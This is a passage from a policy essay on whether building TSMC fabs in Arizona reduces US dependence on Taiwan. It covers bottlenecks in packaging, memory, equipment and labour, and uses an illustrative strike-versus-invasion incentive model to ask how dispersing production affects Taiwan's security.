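Even if every announced fab were running, Arizona would need continual help from abroad. TSMC develops its new processes in Hsinchu, in northern Taiwan, and the research centre planned for Arizona is small by comparison. Without Hsinchu, the American fabs could keep making the chips they already made, but each new generation would be late or might never arrive. Amodei and other AI executives buy the most advanced chips, so losing Hsinchu would hurt them within a few years.

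Packaging is a more immediate problem. TSMC made its first wafers of Nvidia's Blackwell processors in Arizona in October 2025, but David Feith, a former White House official now at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a forum in Taipei in June 2026 that American-made wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). He was answering rumours that the United States would no longer need Taiwan within 18 months.

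A finished AI processor needs a chip, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of the three sets the limit:

processors available without Taiwan = the smallest of (wafers, packaging, memory)

with each measured as a share of what buyers need. Suppose factories outside Taiwan could supply 40% of the wafers, 80% of the memory and 10% of the packaging. Buyers would get 10% of their processors. Doubling the number of wafers would not change this, but doubling the packaging would double the number of processors.

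The United States already has some advanced packaging capacity. Intel runs a plant in New Mexico, and in June 2026 TSMC signed a ten-year agreement with the American company Amkor, which is building one in Arizona. But TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how the company is turning sugarcane fields around the city of Taibao into one of the world's largest packaging bases.

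Memory would still come mainly from South Korea. SK hynix plans to stack high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in Indiana from 2028, but it would make the memory chips in South Korea. Micron, the American supplier, has produced most of its HBM in Japan and Taiwan and is building a memory factory in Idaho. A war in Korea would therefore reduce the supply of HBM drastically, even with factories in Arizona, while losing Taiwan would reduce it a little.

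Factories in the United States would still get every EUV machine from ASML, in the Netherlands. According to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026), the Netherlands is unlikely to restrict sales to Taiwan, and it has even less reason to restrict sales to the United States. The Stimson Center also notes that chipmakers need gallium and germanium, which come almost entirely from Chinese companies. Factories in Arizona need these metals as much as factories in Taiwan do.

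The last shortage is of workers. In 2023 TSMC postponed its first Arizona fab, saying it lacked skilled workers to install the machines, and flew in specialists from Taiwan. About half of its 2,200 employees there in 2024 had come from Taiwan. TSMC expects the whole site to employ more than 18,000 people, according to Evertiq. Feith named factory permits and labour restrictions as the main obstacles in the United States.

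Even with these gaps, the announced plants would be a large gain, because South Korea and the Netherlands are much safer than Taiwan, and China would have to attack American soil to stop the Arizona fabs.

### Does dispersal make Taiwan safer?

John Cheng, a retired businessman from Hong Kong, argued in the Taipei Times that the silicon shield was never a guarantee. He wrote that the United States would defend Taiwan to prevent the collapse of the regional order in Asia, whether or not TSMC was there. He argued that spreading production while keeping innovation in Taiwan would make the company "a trusted global partner" instead of a single point of failure. He added that if China took the island, the world would depend on China for TSMC's chips, at least for a while.

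Juan Fernando Herrera Ramos, a Honduran lawyer living in Taiwan, argues in Ketagalan Media that Taiwan's leverage comes from having the newest technology. He thinks factories abroad add to it, because American companies, workers and politicians would then lose money and jobs in a war in the Taiwan Strait. But they would lose less if the Arizona factories could run without Taiwan, which is the purpose of building them. Herrera Ramos accepts this. He expects this leverage to protect Taiwan for the rest of the decade but to weaken if American governments go on to erode Taiwan's technological lead.

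Others think the silicon shield is already weakening. *The Silicon Shield Erosion*, from the Institute for Security and Development Policy in Stockholm, blames American pressure and China's growing ability to make its own chips. It recommends that Taiwan compensate with more mines, small submarines and other cheap weapons against an invasion fleet. Tseng Hsien-ying, a Taipei city councillor and former TSMC engineer, fears that Taiwan will lose money, people, technology and orders, weakening the shield within two to five years. The Global Times readily published his warning, since Beijing benefits if Taiwanese believe that the United States is stripping the island of its industry. Chris Miller told the Taipei forum that anyone who thought Taiwan's industry was being hollowed out had not visited its chip-making cities lately. He is right about the present, but Tseng is worried about the coming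 years.

Much of this dispute is about two different attacks. A Chinese government that wanted to slow American AI might strike the factories. A Chinese government that wanted to rule Taiwan might invade. Moving production affects the two in opposite ways, which the inequality drawn from Thompson's argument can show. Let s be the share of America's advanced chips that come from Taiwan. A strike then pays if

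p × G × s > L + R₀ + s × R꜀

where R꜀ is the part of the retaliation that China would face only because Americans need the chips, and R₀ is the rest. The numbers below start from the most dangerous case, in which p × G is 50, L is 2 and R is 30, and assume that R₀ is 20 and R꜀ is 10. They also assume that an invasion is worth 28 to Beijing after its military losses, however many chips Taiwan makes. All of them are illustrative.

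| Share of US chips from Taiwan | Gain from a strike | Cost to China | Does a strike pay? | Does an invasion pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 31 | Yes | No |
| 70% | 35 | 29 | Yes | No |
| 50% | 25 | 27 | No | Yes |
| 30% | 15 | 25 | No | Yes |

As the share falls, a strike does less damage to American AI and stops being worthwhile. But the United States also has less reason to fight, so China risks less by invading. The result depends mostly on R꜀. If Cheng is right that the United States would defend Taiwan for other reasons, R꜀ is close to zero, invading stays as risky for China, and moving factories only makes Taiwan safer. If chips are a large part of the American interest, moving the factories protects them but leaves the island less safe. Truman's decision to send the Seventh Fleet in 1950, long before TSMC existed, suggests that R₀ is substantial. It is weak evidence about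 R꜀, because no American president has had to decide whether to fight China over Taiwan while depending on the island for AI chips.

American factories do not directly change L, China's own loss. Even if TSMC moved every American order to Arizona, China would still lose the chips it buys from Taiwan. China took 53.8% of Taiwan's chip exports in 2023, down from 61.2% in 2020, according to ISDP, and the decline came from Chinese factories and American export controls.

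### The years before the factories open

The United States will depend heavily on Taiwan until at least 2028, and probably into the 2030s. During that time, Beijing will have the reason to strike early that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick described. In 2027, nearly all American AI processors will still be packaged in Taiwan, even those fabricated in Arizona. Each new plant after that will reduce what a strike could achieve.

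If Beijing mainly wants the island, it has a reason to wait, since Americans might care less about Taiwan in 2035 than they do now. This is probably the stronger of the two motives now, because the American lead in AI is short and Beijing has treated Taiwan as a question of sovereignty. A sudden American breakthrough in AI could make the other motive stronger.

Announcements of new American production can add to the danger, because they change expectations years before they change supply. When an American president says that half the world's chips will soon be made in the United States, leaders in Beijing may conclude that he is preparing to do without Taiwan. Taiwan would then lose some of its protection before the new factories existed, while the United States still depended on it just as much. Lutnick's remark that he could not protect Taiwan without half the chips carried the same risk.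 The Stimson Center found that the administration's forceful approach had already reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States.

Washington and Taipei could make the transition safer by building packaging plants first. These cost less than fabs and, as long as packaging is the scarcest step, would do more to reduce the damage from a strike. Large stocks of HBM and finished processors would help too, though the processors would become outdated quickly. Feith also recommended that Taiwan spend more on drones and similar weapons, since its defence budget was still small for its wealth and the danger it faced. These weapons make an invasion harder wherever the chips are made, and Taiwan could have many of them in place before Arizona's third fab opens.
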